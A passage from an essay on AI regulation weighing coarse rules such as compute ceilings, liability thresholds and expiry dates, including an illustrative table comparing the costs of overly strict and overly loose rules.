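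The two sides therefore agree on most of the duties that impose little burden. They still disagree about rules such as a compute ceiling, which is clearly substantive by Casper and colleagues' definition. Even by Casper and colleagues' own argument, the lack of evidence is a reason against a ceiling, though the harm a ceiling might prevent could outweigh it.

Duties to produce evidence also depend on evaluation more than either side emphasizes, because officials won't learn much from the results of easy tests.

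### What coarse rules still need

All of these rules need some measurement. Someone has to set the level, detect violations and decide when to relax the rule, but these tasks require very different amounts of precision.

Setting a threshold is fairly easy when a mistake would do little harm. If strict liability starts at 100 deaths and that is too high, some families will have to prove negligence, as they do now. If a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP on training compute is too high, developers could legally train the models it was supposed to prevent. A legislature can therefore choose the liability threshold largely by political compromise, but to set the compute ceiling it needs evidence about what models trained with that much compute can do.

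Violations are easiest to detect when an inspector only has to answer a yes-or-no question. Weitzman gives the example of open-pit mines, where measuring the pollution that seeps into the ground is difficult or impossible but checking whether the owner has installed the required equipment is fairly simple. Rules that require fixed security practices have the same advantage. A compute ceiling is harder to enforce, because a company can divide a training run among several data centers or understate how efficiently its chips worked.

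Relaxing a rule may require stronger evidence than any other decision, and a strict rule can prevent anyone from collecting it. Under a ceiling on training compute, nobody trains the larger models whose tests might show that the ceiling is too low. Regulators could allow a few supervised training runs above the ceiling, but those runs would carry some of the danger it was meant to prevent. Regulators could also study smaller models that use better methods, though these might not behave like larger ones.

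Setting an expiry date for a duty makes someone reconsider it, but the drafter still has to decide who bears the burden of proof if the evidence remains inconclusive, as in a licensing law. If tests are too weak to show whether a containment duty is still necessary, the duty will end after three years under a law that requires the regulator to prove it necessary, but will stay in force under one that requires developers to prove it unnecessary.

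### Too strict or too loose

Suppose a ceiling that is too low costs $30 billion a year in lost benefits, such as medicines that arrive late. A ceiling that is too high creates an extra yearly chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe. The cost of each mistake also depends on how long it takes to correct. These figures are invented, but they show how much the time matters:

| Strict mistake lasts | Loose mistake lasts | The strict mistake is cheaper if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above |
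|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 years | 1.5 percent |
| 1 year | 5 years | 0.3 percent |
| 10 years | 5 years | 3 percent |

In the second row, a strict rule lasting one year costs $30 billion. The expected cost of a loose rule lasting five years is $10 trillion times the yearly chance of catastrophe, or $30 billion if that chance is 0.3 percent. In the third row, the strict rule lasts ten times as long, so the chance has to be ten times as high to justify it.

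Companies notice an overly strict rule immediately and will lobby against it, while nobody may notice a loose one until there is an accident. But strict rules can also last for decades. Weil blames nuclear regulation and the liability system around it for almost entirely stifling nuclear energy in the United States, even though nuclear power has proved much safer than coal or gas.

A legislature that doesn't know whether the yearly risk is 0.3 or 3 percent can still write a strict rule with a short expiry date and a clear procedure for renewing it. The expiry date limits the harm from being too strict without requiring a better estimate of the risk. It doesn't similarly limit the harm from a loose rule that lets developers release dangerous open-weight models, because tightening the rule later won't recall the copies.
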